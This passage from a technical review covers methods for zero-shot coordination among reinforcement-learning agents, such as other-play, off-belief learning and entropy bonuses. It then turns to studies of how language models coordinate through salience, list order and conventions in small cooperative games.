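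In another of their examples, one agent has an extra task, which makes the two agents distinguishable, so other-play has one particular agent switch levers after a miss. Treutlein and colleagues found this arbitrary and thought both agents should choose at random again, but that policy scores lower, so no optimal method would learn it. They proposed that designers should be able to share general ideas for an algorithm but not code, parameters or random seeds, and admitted that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

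### Off-belief learning

Other-play also needs a list of symmetries, and finding them in a complicated task is computationally hard. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the list by training a series of agents at the same time, each learning to play with the agent one level below. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) avoids it by controlling what an agent infers from its partner's actions.

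Suppose a Hanabi player tells her partner that a card is green. The partner now knows that the card is green, whatever the two players' habits are. This is grounded information. If they have also agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the partner can infer that it is playable, but a stranger who makes that inference may be wrong. Off-belief learning trains an agent to use grounded information alone, in the following steps:

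1. Start with a policy π₀ that acts completely at random.
2. Train a model that estimates the hidden facts, such as the player's own cards, on the assumption that everyone has followed π₀ so far. A random player's choices don't depend on what she can see, so they reveal nothing beyond the facts they disclose.
3. Train a new policy, π₁. On each turn, draw a possible state of the game from the model, apply the agent's action to it, and simulate the partner's reply on the assumption that the partner follows π₁ from now on.
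4. Reward the agent according to how the simulated play turns out.

The agent therefore treats past actions as random and future actions as sensible, whereas a level-1 player in a cognitive hierarchy expects her partner to act at random in the future as well. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light as a signal, pay 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or quit for a payoff of 1.

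Self-play agents used the light as a code for the animal and earned 10 with their own partners. With agents from other runs, they earned 10 about half the time and lost 10 otherwise. Level-1 agents quit, because showing the animal to a partner who guesses at random doesn't help. Off-belief agents removed the barrier to show the animal and earned 5 with every partner.

For a given starting policy, this procedure has only one solution. On the last turn, beliefs about the past are fixed, so the values of the last player's options are fixed. Those values determine the values on the turn before, and so on back to the start. A small amount of randomness in the policy breaks exact ties. Separate training runs should therefore produce the same agent, apart from errors in training.

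Repeating the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀ lets agents draw inferences again in a controlled way. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner has acted like a level-1 agent, so if the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. In Hanabi, cross-play scores rose from 20.85 at level 1 to 23.76 at level 4. Average scores with an agent trained to imitate human players rose from 13.56 to 16.76. Other-play agents averaged 8.55 with the same partner.

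The best self-play agents scored about 24, so the level-1 score shows how many points agents lose by using no conventions. People often develop a convention with a new partner during a game, and Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents can't do this.

Off-belief learning guarantees a single solution only when players take turns. If they act simultaneously, neither has a past action to interpret, and the method reduces to self-play. A designer can put simultaneous moves in an artificial order and hide the first move from the second player, but this doesn't help in the lever game. The second player assumes the first pulled a lever at random, so she picks one of the 1.0 levers, as a level-1 player does. Other-play finds the odd lever because it evaluates what happens when both agents use the same rule.

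### Learning the symmetries

A designer could also keep other-play and have a program find the symmetries. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, did this with a looser definition of symmetry. Among policies that keep a little randomness so that they try every action, an expected return symmetry is a relabelling that turns any policy that is optimal in self-play into another optimal one. The rewards and events along the way may differ as long as the total reward is the same. For example, if matching on one option gives a reward at once and matching on another gives the same reward a step later, swapping the two options is an expected return symmetry but not a strict symmetry.

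With no relabellings, other-play is the same as self-play. If the set of relabellings could turn any policy into any other, agents would learn the best reply to a partner who plays at random. Muglich and colleagues want a set that covers the good policies a stranger might have learned but not the bad ones.

Each designer first trains several policies in self-play and freezes them. A program then swaps pairs of actions and looks for a matching change in the observations that lets the frozen policies score as well as before. The designer keeps the best of these relabellings and uses them in other-play. In Hanabi, each designer trained six policies and kept 11 relabellings. The resulting agents averaged 21.64 points when paired with agents from other designers, compared with 8.61 for other-play with all 120 colour symmetries and 4.02 for self-play.

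The results are much less impressive on Overcooked V2, in which two agents prepare and deliver food in a shared kitchen. The new method raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered the self-play score from 162 to 28. Its agents were more consistent with each other mainly because they were all much worse at the task.

The method also fails in the two-round game with two levers, because no relabelling of levers turns "repeat" into "switch". Adding a third lever solves that problem. If two agents pull different levers in the first round, they can both pull the remaining lever in the second, and if they pull the same lever, repeating is the only option that stands out.

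### More randomness in training

Forkel and colleagues found that a standard training method can produce compatible agents without any list of symmetries. Developers often add a bonus to the reward for entropy, meaning how spread out an agent's choices are, so that agents keep exploring. A coefficient α sets the size of the bonus, and researchers usually keep α small.

In the three-action game, a large bonus keeps both agents close to random. Against a random partner, actions 1 and 2 are each worth (2 − 2 + 1)/3, or one third, and action 3 is worth 1, so action 3 becomes the most likely choice. With a small bonus, a slight lean towards action 1 or action 2 grows until the agents settle on that action. Forkel and colleagues found that agents stopped splitting into incompatible groups at some α between 1.0 and 1.2.

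Forkel and colleagues proved that every cooperative task of this kind has such a threshold. Above it, training always leads to the same equivariant joint policy, whatever the starting point. The proof assumes that the agent stores separate values for every possible history and continuously follows the exact direction of improvement. An earlier version of the paper also covered training in finite steps with noisy estimates, but they found a mistake in that part and now present that result as a conjecture.

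Agents trained this way act too randomly to score well, so after training the developer makes each agent always take its most likely action. In two-player Hanabi, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 left the self-play score almost unchanged and raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45. The effect was even larger with more players, and with four the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10.

| Method, two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play | Source |
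|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, 2020 | 23.97 | 2.52 | Hu and colleagues |
| Other-play, 2020 | 23.93 | 15.32 | Hu and colleagues |
| Off-belief learning, level 4, 2021 | 24.10 | 23.76 | Hu and colleagues |
| Expected return symmetries, 2025 | 23.74 | 21.64 | Muglich and colleagues |
| Off-belief learning, level 6, 2025 | 24.35 | 24.30 | Forkel and colleagues |
| High entropy, 2025 | 24.48 | 24.45 | Forkel and colleagues |

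The rows are not strictly comparable because the research teams used different networks and base algorithms. The comparison within the high-entropy experiments is cleaner because only the size of the bonus changed. It also suggests that some earlier studies may have exaggerated the advantage of special methods by comparing them with self-play agents trained with too small a bonus.

High entropy doesn't always lead to the best equivariant policy. Forkel and colleagues used a version of the cat-and-dog game in which showing Bob the animal costs either 3 or 8. At a cost of 3, agents trained with enough entropy learned to show it, for a total of 7. At a cost of 8, showing the animal is still the best equivariant policy, since 2 is more than the 1 that Alice gets by quitting, but the agents learned to quit. During training, Bob is too random for Alice to rely on. At the policy the theorem describes,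 an action worth Q has a probability proportional to e^(Q/α). With α at 8.1, Bob names the animal he has just seen only 71 per cent of the time. His turn is worth about 6.7 on average, which covers a cost of 3 but not a cost of 8. (This calculation is original, based on their formula.)

The same reasoning suggests that the method fails in the lever game. The odd lever has the lowest expected reward against a nearly random partner, so above the threshold it is always the least likely choice. Taking the most likely action then leaves the agents guessing among the other nine. In Yokai, a newer cooperative benchmark, cross-play matched self-play only when the bonus was so large that the agents could barely learn the task.

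### Training with many kinds of partner

Other methods train an agent to cope with partners that have different habits. A developer builds a pool of partners and then trains one agent to do well with the whole pool. The result depends on which partners are in the pool. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way on self-play partners in the lever game would learn to pick at random among the 1.0 levers, since its partners never pull the odd one.

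Partners from separate runs often behave too similarly to be useful. One remedy is to reward each new partner for scoring well with itself and badly with the existing ones. If λ sets the weight of the penalty, partner j maximises

J_SP(π_j) − λ × (its highest cross-play score with any other partner in the pool).

*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) describes how a partner may learn a handshake, an opening move that identifies a copy of itself, and play badly whenever the other agent doesn't return it. Such a partner has no real alternative strategy to teach. An earlier remedy began some practice games with a mismatched pair and finished them with a matched pair, so agents had to play well from positions a stranger had helped create. This requires much more practice, and Loo and colleagues made it more efficient by simulating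 the games with a learned model of the task.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) train varied partners by penalising them for entering certain states. For example, a cook who loses points for passing one counter has to find another route to the stove to avoid the penalty. The main agent then practises without penalties, both with these partners and with copies of itself.

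One test of state blocking used a task in which four agents start in the middle of a five-by-five grid and must each reach a different goal. The agents can divide the goals among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained with state blocking averaged 957 when playing with agents from other training runs, compared with 236 for the best of five other methods and 77 for plain self-play. All the methods scored above 940 when agents played with partners from their own run. In four kitchen layouts of the original Overcooked, state blocking also scored highest with agents from other runs, though its lead varied widely.

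| Overcooked layout | State blocking, self-play | State blocking, cross-play | Best other method, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 246 | 168 | 107 |
| Coordination Ring | 333 | 316 | 175 |
| Cramped Room | 257 | 256 | 227 |
| Forced Coordination | 193 | 160 | 140 |

In a study with 40 people, agents trained with state blocking scored highest on all five layouts tested and bumped into their human partners least often. Kang and colleagues tuned their method's settings separately for each environment, which may explain part of its lead. They blocked at most a few states at a time, and blocking one usually worked best. They left open whether tasks with more agents, and therefore more possible conventions, would require blocking more.

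A single agent trained with a varied pool of partners may learn a compromise that suits none of them especially well. Ni and colleagues instead sort the pool into groups whose members play well together, and train a specialist for each group. During a game of Overcooked, several models predict the partner's next goal, such as fetching an onion or delivering a dish. One model is trained on all the groups, and each of the others on a single group. The agent picks the group model whose predictions are closest to the general model's and uses that group's specialist. This method matched or beat a single agent trained with the whole pool on six of seven Overcooked layouts when agents could see the whole kitchen, and on all seven when they could see only part of it.

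This method needs no list of symmetries, but the designer still has to write down the possible aims. Ni and colleagues used a list of 44 and also tried lists of 11 and 6. Average scores were similar, though slightly higher with the longer lists. A short list can make two strategies look the same, and the agent may then choose the wrong specialist.

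## What language models find salient

Agents trained with methods such as other-play learn to ignore labels, but language models learn associations with labels from human writing. Developers train a model to predict the next piece of text, so it associates Saturday night with going out, and Paris with capital cities, before it faces any coordination task. Different companies probably use much of the same writing, so a label that means nothing to two reinforcement-learning agents can single out the same option for two language models. In Bacharach's terms, many attributes are available to both models from the start.

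Hayler and colleagues add that a language model can act on a written description of a task without practising it. The model can use the wording to coordinate, which reinforcement-learning agents have found hard to do. These associations don't cover everything, and models often fail when they must agree on the meaning of an arbitrary signal. An association helps a model work with people only if people would choose the same option.

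### The same questions for people and models

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the 28 questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people, 14 from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham. One question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, each worth 10 points. The models answered every question under three instructions:

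- **Pick:** choose an option and earn its points, whatever anyone else does.
- **Guess:** guess what another language model chooses, and earn the points if the guess is right.
- **Coordinate:** choose an option, and earn its points only if another language model chooses the same one.

Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orderings of the options. The main results cover seven open-weight models, which anyone can download: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss. Aharon and colleagues concentrated on these because they show their full reasoning.

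To measure agreement, they used the coordination index, which is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If n players answer a question and m_j of them choose option j, then

CI = sum over all options j of m_j(m_j − 1) / n(n − 1).

Suppose ten players face four options and their choices split 7, 1, 1 and 1. The seven who agree form 7 × 6 = 42 matching ordered pairs out of 10 × 9 = 90, so the index is 42/90, or 0.47. Players are more likely to match by luck when there are fewer options, so the normalised index multiplies this fraction by the number of options, which gives 1.87. The normalised index averages 1 when players choose at random and equals the number of options when they all agree.

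A score above 1 can still come from a habit that has nothing to do with the options. A model that always takes the first option on a list of five would score about 1.6 if the three orderings each began with a different option, because its 90 answers would fall on only three of the five. (This calculation is original.)

### Who agreed with whom

When pooled, the seven models agreed with each other more than people did under "pick", but their lead shrank under "guess" and "coordinate". They stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The table gives the average normalised index for people and for two of the model families, first with the plain instructions and then with an added prompt about human culture.

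| | People | Llama | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 2.58 | 1.82 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.47 | 2.11 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

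Models from one family agreed more than the mixed group did, because their answers varied less. Aharon and colleagues write that people still beat single families in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate", but their own averages put Llama slightly ahead on both, so the size of the human lead is uncertain. The family scores also overstate how well the models would coordinate with unfamiliar partners, because about a third of the pairs in the Llama index, and half of those in the Qwen index, compare two runs of the same model.

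Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on the questions as a supplement, but they draw none of their conclusions from these closed models. Their findings about salience therefore describe models released in 2024 and 2025.

### What stood out to the models

The biggest gaps between people and models were on three Nottingham questions. People asked to coordinate on a time of the week overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Most people chose Florida from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, while the models tended to choose whichever place was listed first. People chose money from a list of prizes that also included champagne, chocolate, nothing and a trophy, and reached an index of 4.33 out of 5. The models most often chose chocolate and reached 2.71.

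On a fourth question, which offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people under "pick" and "guess" mostly chose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. This property singles out one year, so two models that both notice it will match. But few people would think of it, so a model that relies on it with a human partner makes the mistake that Bacharach and Stahl called noticer bias.

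Aharon and colleagues compared these habits more systematically using four kinds of salience that Sarit Kraus and colleagues described in 2000. An option can be the only one with some property, the only one without it, the central one, or the largest or smallest. GPT-5.2 sorted the answers into these groups. In Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B relied heavily on central options, while people used nearly all of the cues. In Amsterdam, the model spread its choices more evenly. People there favoured extreme options when they picked or guessed, but shifted to the only option without some property when they had to coordinate. The sorting depends on one language model's judgement of what counts as central or extreme, so the broad contrast is more reliable than the details.

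List order mattered even more. Models often explained that they chose the first option because another language model would probably do the same. This works if both partners see the options in the same order. If they don't, choosing the first option, like choosing by lever number, doesn't help them coordinate.

Longer reasoning did not correct these habits. Aharon and colleagues ran both sizes of GPT-oss at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found no clear improvement on the questions; some scores fell. The larger model often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments but still chose the first option.

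### Prompting for human culture

Aharon and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt. In one, they recommended choosing an option entirely different from the other options. In another, they explained the four kinds of salience and ranked them. In the third, they told the model that it was from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a person from the same city, and that it should choose based on what the two of them would like.

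On the Nottingham questions, the first two did little for the mixed group of models, and Llama and Qwen coordinated less well under them than under the plain instructions. They did help on particular questions. When told to look for the odd one out, almost all the models chose Ontario, the only Canadian province on the list. Their index under "coordinate" rose to 2.86, nearly the same as people's 2.88, but people had agreed on Florida. Two groups can therefore each have a high index and still fail to coordinate with each other.

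The culture prompt raised the scores in every row of the table, and the mixed group then scored as high as people or higher. On the question about times of the week, the models chose Saturday night almost every time, for an index of 4.74. But the prompt changes two things at once, bringing up culture and replacing the other language model with a human partner. Every model also received this prompt, which separate developers could not count on.

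Too much local knowledge can make a model worse at matching local people's choices. With the culture prompt and high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year, and it chose red from a list of colours because the club plays in red. However, 1978 was not the year most people in Nottingham chose.

Aharon and colleagues also pooled GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's. Under "coordinate", the mixture scored 0.54 lower than people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. On a question with five options, a drop of 0.87 makes a match about 17 percentage points less likely. The culture prompt reduced the drops to 0.09 and 0.49, so the model became a better partner for people, but still not as good as another person.

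In a further test, models used terrain maps from 65 real searches for missing hikers to predict where each hiker was found. Prompts about human movement and landmarks helped little overall, and the best cut the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker was found somewhere prominent, such as a trail junction or a lake, the same prompt cut the error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. GPT-5.5 saw the true location when it made that judgement, so rescuers could not know beforehand when the prompt would help.

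### Dividing disks without talking

The questions reward only agreement. Aharon and colleagues also tested GPT-oss on the Bargaining Table, a game in which the players want to agree but prefer different outcomes. Each player has a square on a nine-by-nine board, with disks of different values scattered around it. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree on a disk, the player they assigned it to gets its value. If they disagree, each loses 20 per cent of its value.

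Any division that both players propose is a Nash equilibrium, so a board with five disks has 32 of them. Players can choose among these by distance, giving each disk to the player whose square is nearer. Dor Mizrahi and colleagues had recorded how 93 students played ten of these games, and Aharon and colleagues matched the model and several simple programs with the students' choices.

Two programs that each claim every disk lose 20.8 points apiece over the ten games. Each program's loss is 20 per cent of the disks' total value, so the disks are worth 104 points in all, the most a pair could earn together.

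| Pair | Joint total, out of 104 |
|---|---|
| Two people | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss and a person | 60.8 or 61.3 |
| A program that gives each disk to the nearer player, and a person | 65.6 or 75.7 |
| A program that claims every disk, and a person | 26.4 or 29.6 |
| Two programs that claim every disk | −41.6 |

Where the table has two figures, they are for the two sides the program or model could play. GPT-oss did better with people than people did with each other, and it behaved much like the program that goes by distance. That program did better still, so the model didn't get the full benefit of this simple rule.

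Model size mainly affected the human partner's payoff. With the plain prompt, the 20B and 120B versions both earned about 28.5 points, but people earned 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one. More reasoning again did not raise the payoffs. Prompting the larger model to be greedy or cooperative changed its results by only about a point.

### The same game as a story and as a table

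In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, many of them newer, on 1,535 short stories about risks from AI. Each story has the structure of a two-player game, and 180 are coordination games with two equally good ways to match. In one, two hospitals must each adopt a technical standard, Alpha or Beta, and both lose out if they choose differently. The models played against copies of themselves. Players choosing at random would match half the time.

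| Presentation of the coordination games | Matched |
|---|---|
| Story alone | 80% |
| Story with payoffs as numbers | 85% |
| Story with payoffs, options in random order | 75% |
| Payoffs alone, with options called Action A and Action B | about 97% |

The set of models varies slightly from row to row. Random ordering lowered agreement by 10.5 percentage points on average, so part of the agreement came from position alone. Agreement fell by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but for GPT-4o it fell from 69 to 52 per cent, barely above chance. In the hospital story, Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for a focal point and chose Alpha because it came first both in the alphabet and in the text.

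The models scored highest with the bare payoff table because they could choose only by the order of the actions. They matched almost perfectly by using that order, which would not help if each player's table were shuffled separately.

Removing the story had the opposite effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Among the 14 models that played both versions, mutual cooperation fell from about half of the games to about 3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 98 per cent to zero. Adding numbers to the stories had a smaller effect in the same direction. Across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if both are aggressive, the models reached the best joint outcome 10.6 points less often and a Nash equilibrium 7.7 points more often. In games where both players want to match but each prefers a different option, bare payoffs lowered matching by 23 points.

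These shifts look like a change from the we-frame to the I-frame. A story about two hospitals or two governments brings shared consequences to mind, while a table of numbers draws attention to a player's own score. Cobben and colleagues found some support for this in 12,255 written explanations from four models. When the pair reached the best joint outcome, explanations that appealed to total welfare were 21 points more common, and those that appealed to a player's own payoff were 27 points less common. These are correlations, and the mix of games also affects them, since some games lend themselves to one kind of argument more than another.

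Pairing different models lowered matching in the coordination games by 7.5 points on average, so most of the agreement remained. Cobben and colleagues could calculate this by recombining existing answers, because their prompts did not describe the partner.

### Reasoning about a partner, or a shared bias

Two models can give the same answer because each predicts what the other will choose, or because they share habits that would have produced that answer without a partner. A habit is just as useful when the partner shares it, but a model that relies on habit can't detect when a particular partner doesn't.

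In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, Ihle (2025) asked five models from five companies to match each other's answers to 75 short prompts such as "An island". A model earned one point for each of the other four that gave exactly the same answer. The models averaged between 1.64 and 1.84 points per prompt, so a pair of models matched about 43 per cent of the time on average. All five answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Grok 4 answered "Grok" when asked for an AI model, which is hard to explain as a prediction of the others' answers.

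One reader objected that the results showed shared bias rather than mutual reasoning. Ihle replied that the models' written reasoning discussed the other models, and quoted Claude looking for a "Schelling point answer". But a model can write about its partner and still give the answer it would have given anyway. Ihle agreed that it would help to have a baseline in which the models answered the same prompts without being asked to match.

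The "pick" instruction provides this baseline for Bardsley and colleagues' questions. When the instruction changed from "pick" to "coordinate", people's normalised index rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. Llama's rose by 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both cities. On the question about prizes, the models' index was slightly lower under "coordinate" than under "pick". Most of the agreement among these models was already present under "pick", whereas people agreed much more when told to coordinate.

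*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models also give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, which have no single right answer and involve no partner. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that any two answers to the same prompt will look somewhat alike. It found that 20 to 32 per cent of answer pairs expressing different ideas passed the earlier paper's similarity threshold, and it leaves open whether the effect is real. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), the average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. This fits Aharon and colleagues' finding that models from one family agree more than a mixed group, although similar wording is a looser standard than choosing the same option.

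Games that reward players for choosing differently from each other give a sharper test, because a shared habit leads both players to the same choice. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that their partner was the same model and had them play single rounds without communication. They rotated the action labels so that a preference for the first option would not be mistaken for coordination. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for doing as well as the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy.

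Several small open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, had positive scores when they had to match but scored below −0.5 when they had to differ, as shared bias predicts. But GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two developer-hosted models, scored at least 0.86 when its copies had to differ. Identical copies can do that only if they act on something that differs between them. Sinishaw and colleagues queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, which might have been enough, though they describe the players' information as symmetric. Even then, the copies could have followed a convention learned from text, such as "Player 1 takes the first option", without reasoning about each other.

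An experiment that separates the explanations more cleanly would keep the options fixed and change only what the model knows about its situation.

| Change | If the model relies on a shared bias | If it reasons about its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ask it to match a partner instead of picking freely | Same answer | Moves to the answer it expects from the partner |
| Describe the partner as a person instead of a language model | Same answer | Moves towards people's usual answers |
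| Say that each partner's list is shuffled separately | Still prefers the first option | Stops using position |

Each row needs models from several developers, since copies of one model could score well through habits that only they share. Existing studies cover parts of this design. The comparison of "pick" with "coordinate" suggests that shared bias explains the older open-weight models' agreement. The culture prompt changed answers when it introduced a human partner, but it also told the model which considerations to use. Aharon and colleagues did not test the last row. They shuffled the options without mentioning it in the prompt, so a model that took the first option and expected its partner to do the same may have reasoned soundly from what it knew.

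## When wording and payoffs point different ways

In the question about times of the week, every option was worth ten points, so the models that Aharon and colleagues tested could coordinate only through the wording. In most tasks the payoffs differ, and the option that stands out in the description may not have the highest payoff or be the safest choice with a stranger. Hayler and colleagues studied this conflict in very small games, where failures are easier to explain than in long games. *Benchmarking Language Agents on Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Game Worlds* put teams of identical models into a long survival game with exploration, trading and combat. The 13 models averaged about 6 per cent of the maximum reward, which could reflect poor planning as much as poor coordination.

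### Text agents and code agents

Hayler and colleagues used language models as text agents and as code agents. Before each move, a text agent receives the rules, its role, the history of the game and the legal actions, and it replies with its reasoning and one action. A code agent receives the rules once and writes a short Python program for each of the two roles, and the programs then play without the model. The researchers warn the code agent that its programs will meet programs written independently, perhaps by other models, and that incompatible conventions often cause failure.

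In the self-play test, one model takes both roles, or both programs come from the same answer. The same-model test pairs programs that one model wrote in separate runs, so it applies only to code agents. The cross-model test pairs agents built on different models.

The table lists failure rates for text agents in self-play on the nine tasks. A game counts as a failure if the pair's reward is at or below a fixed threshold, which is zero in Cat and Dog. The two models are xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

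| Task | What the pair must do | Grok 4.1 Fast failed | GPT-5.2 failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | One player sees an animal and the other must name it | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Ten rounds of a similar game, with levers for animals and shapes for signals | 4% | 16% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions with permuted signals | The same, but hidden wiring connects the sender's buttons to the shapes | 8% | 14% |
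| Tiny Hanabi | The first player's move can tell the second which card she holds, and one code pays best | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | The same, but two codes pay equally well | 21% | 20% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row | 14% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends of a tunnel that has room for only one in the middle | 0% | 2% |
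| Matrix Game | Choose a row and a column that meet at a high-paying cell of an 11-by-11 grid | 34% | 22% |
| Permuted Levers | Pull the same one of five levers, ten times, with different numbering for each player | 2% | 2% |

Hayler and colleagues regard both models' failure rates as high in seven of the nine tasks, all but Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. Their standard is strict because the tasks are so simple that a robust pair should almost never fail. By a looser standard, Grok's 4 per cent failure rate in Ad-Hoc Conventions would be acceptable. The definition of failure in Permuted Levers is lenient, though, since a pair fails only if it never matches in ten rounds.

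### When a signal is worth the risk

Hu and colleagues used Cat and Dog, the game with Alice, Bob and the light, to explain off-belief learning. If Alice gives up 5 to show Bob the animal, his correct guess earns 10 and the pair nets 5. If she signals with the light instead, the pair gains 10 when Bob reads it correctly and loses 10 when he doesn't.

Let p be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. Signalling is then worth

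10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5 instead, so once Alice has signalled, he should guess whenever p is above 0.525. If p lies between the two figures, Bob is right to guess after a signal that Alice was wrong to send.

Now suppose a population of agents is split between two conventions, "on means cat" and "on means dog", and x is the share that holds the more common one. Two agents drawn at random hold the same convention with probability x² + (1 − x)². This exceeds 0.75 only if x is above (2 + √2)/4, or about 85 per cent. (These thresholds, and the figures in the next table, are original calculations from the game's payoffs.)

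| Share holding the common convention | Signalling, average over all pairs | Signalling, if Alice holds the common one | Signalling, if Alice holds the rare one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 5 | −5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 6 | −6 |
| 85% | 4.9 | 7 | −7 |
| 95% | 8.1 | 9 | −9 |

At 80 per cent, four Alices in five would gain by signalling, but the population would do better if everyone revealed the animal. The same gap between player and designer appeared in the example of the wavy-grained block. An Alice who doesn't know whether her convention is the common one should use the designer's figure.

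The text agents fell well short of these thresholds, even with partners running the same model. Over 100 games, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 with 53 failures, and GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 with 9. If nobody quit, these published figures imply that Alice revealed the animal 3 times and signalled 97 times with Grok, 44 of them successfully, and revealed it 74 times and signalled 26 times with GPT-5.2, 17 of them successfully. Grok's signals therefore worked about 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2's about 65 per cent, so both models would have scored more by always revealing.

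### Conventions that seem natural

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 relied on opposite conventions for the light, and each described its own as natural. A convention can seem natural to a model because it associates the words that way, but this is little evidence that its partner does too. The code agents made the same mistake more confidently. All five models tested (Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) mostly wrote programs that signalled with the light, although the safe option appeared in their reasoning.

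The table gives the code agents' average scores on the five tasks that have a safe option, along with the score a pair gets by always choosing that option.

| Task | Self-play | Same model, separate runs | Different models | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 50 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions with permuted signals | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 | 50 |
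| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |

In Cat and Dog, GPT-5.2's programs scored 9.54 with each other but averaged −3.03 with programs from other companies' models. Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored 10 with each other and averaged −1.63 with other companies'. A developer who tested her model only with itself would have found nothing wrong. The same-model figures are rough because each is based on only three pairs of programs.

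Many code agents chose their conventions by putting the words in order and matching the first animal with the first signal. This seemingly neutral rule led to different conventions because the agents ordered the signals differently. Some put "on" before "off" and paired the cat with the light on. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and paired the cat with the light off. Alphabetical order also puts "off" first, though the usual phrase puts "on" first.

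Alphabetical order also depends on language. Hayler and colleagues point out that *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German, which reverses the order of the animals. The signals may switch places too, depending on the words used. If the German description calls them *an* (on) and *aus* (off), "on" comes first, and alphabetical order again pairs the cat with "off". If it uses the verbs *einschalten* and *ausschalten*, "off" comes first, and the cat is paired with "on". (The German signal words are this report's own examples.) Two agents could therefore follow the same rule and still disagree because a translator chose a different word.

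In Ad-Hoc Conventions, the players learn the right answer after each round, so they could repair a mismatch. Yet the models often wrote programs that fixed a code in advance. Grok paired the square with the blue lever because the prompt listed them first. Gemini sorted the words alphabetically and paired the circle with blue. DeepSeek revealed the lever in the first round, then used the square to mean "same as last time" and the circle to mean "changed". Each code works well when both players use it, but no two of these codes are compatible.

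In the harder version, hidden wiring makes any fixed pairing of words useless, so Bob has to learn what each signal means. Gemini's program for Bob takes the sure 0.5 in the first round, sees which lever was correct, and guesses from then on, for a total of 90.5. In this version, the average self-play score fell from 96 to 73, but the average score between different models rose from 25 to 51. The averages are noisy, but the rise suggests that removing a tempting verbal convention can help different models coordinate, even though it makes the task harder.

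In other tasks, the arbitrary choice is who goes first. Narrow Tunnel is modelled on a video of two Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player heading right waits, while GPT-5.2's program gives that player priority. If Opus's program heads right and GPT-5.2's heads left, both wait. If they swap places, both try to enter the narrow part at once and the rules block them.

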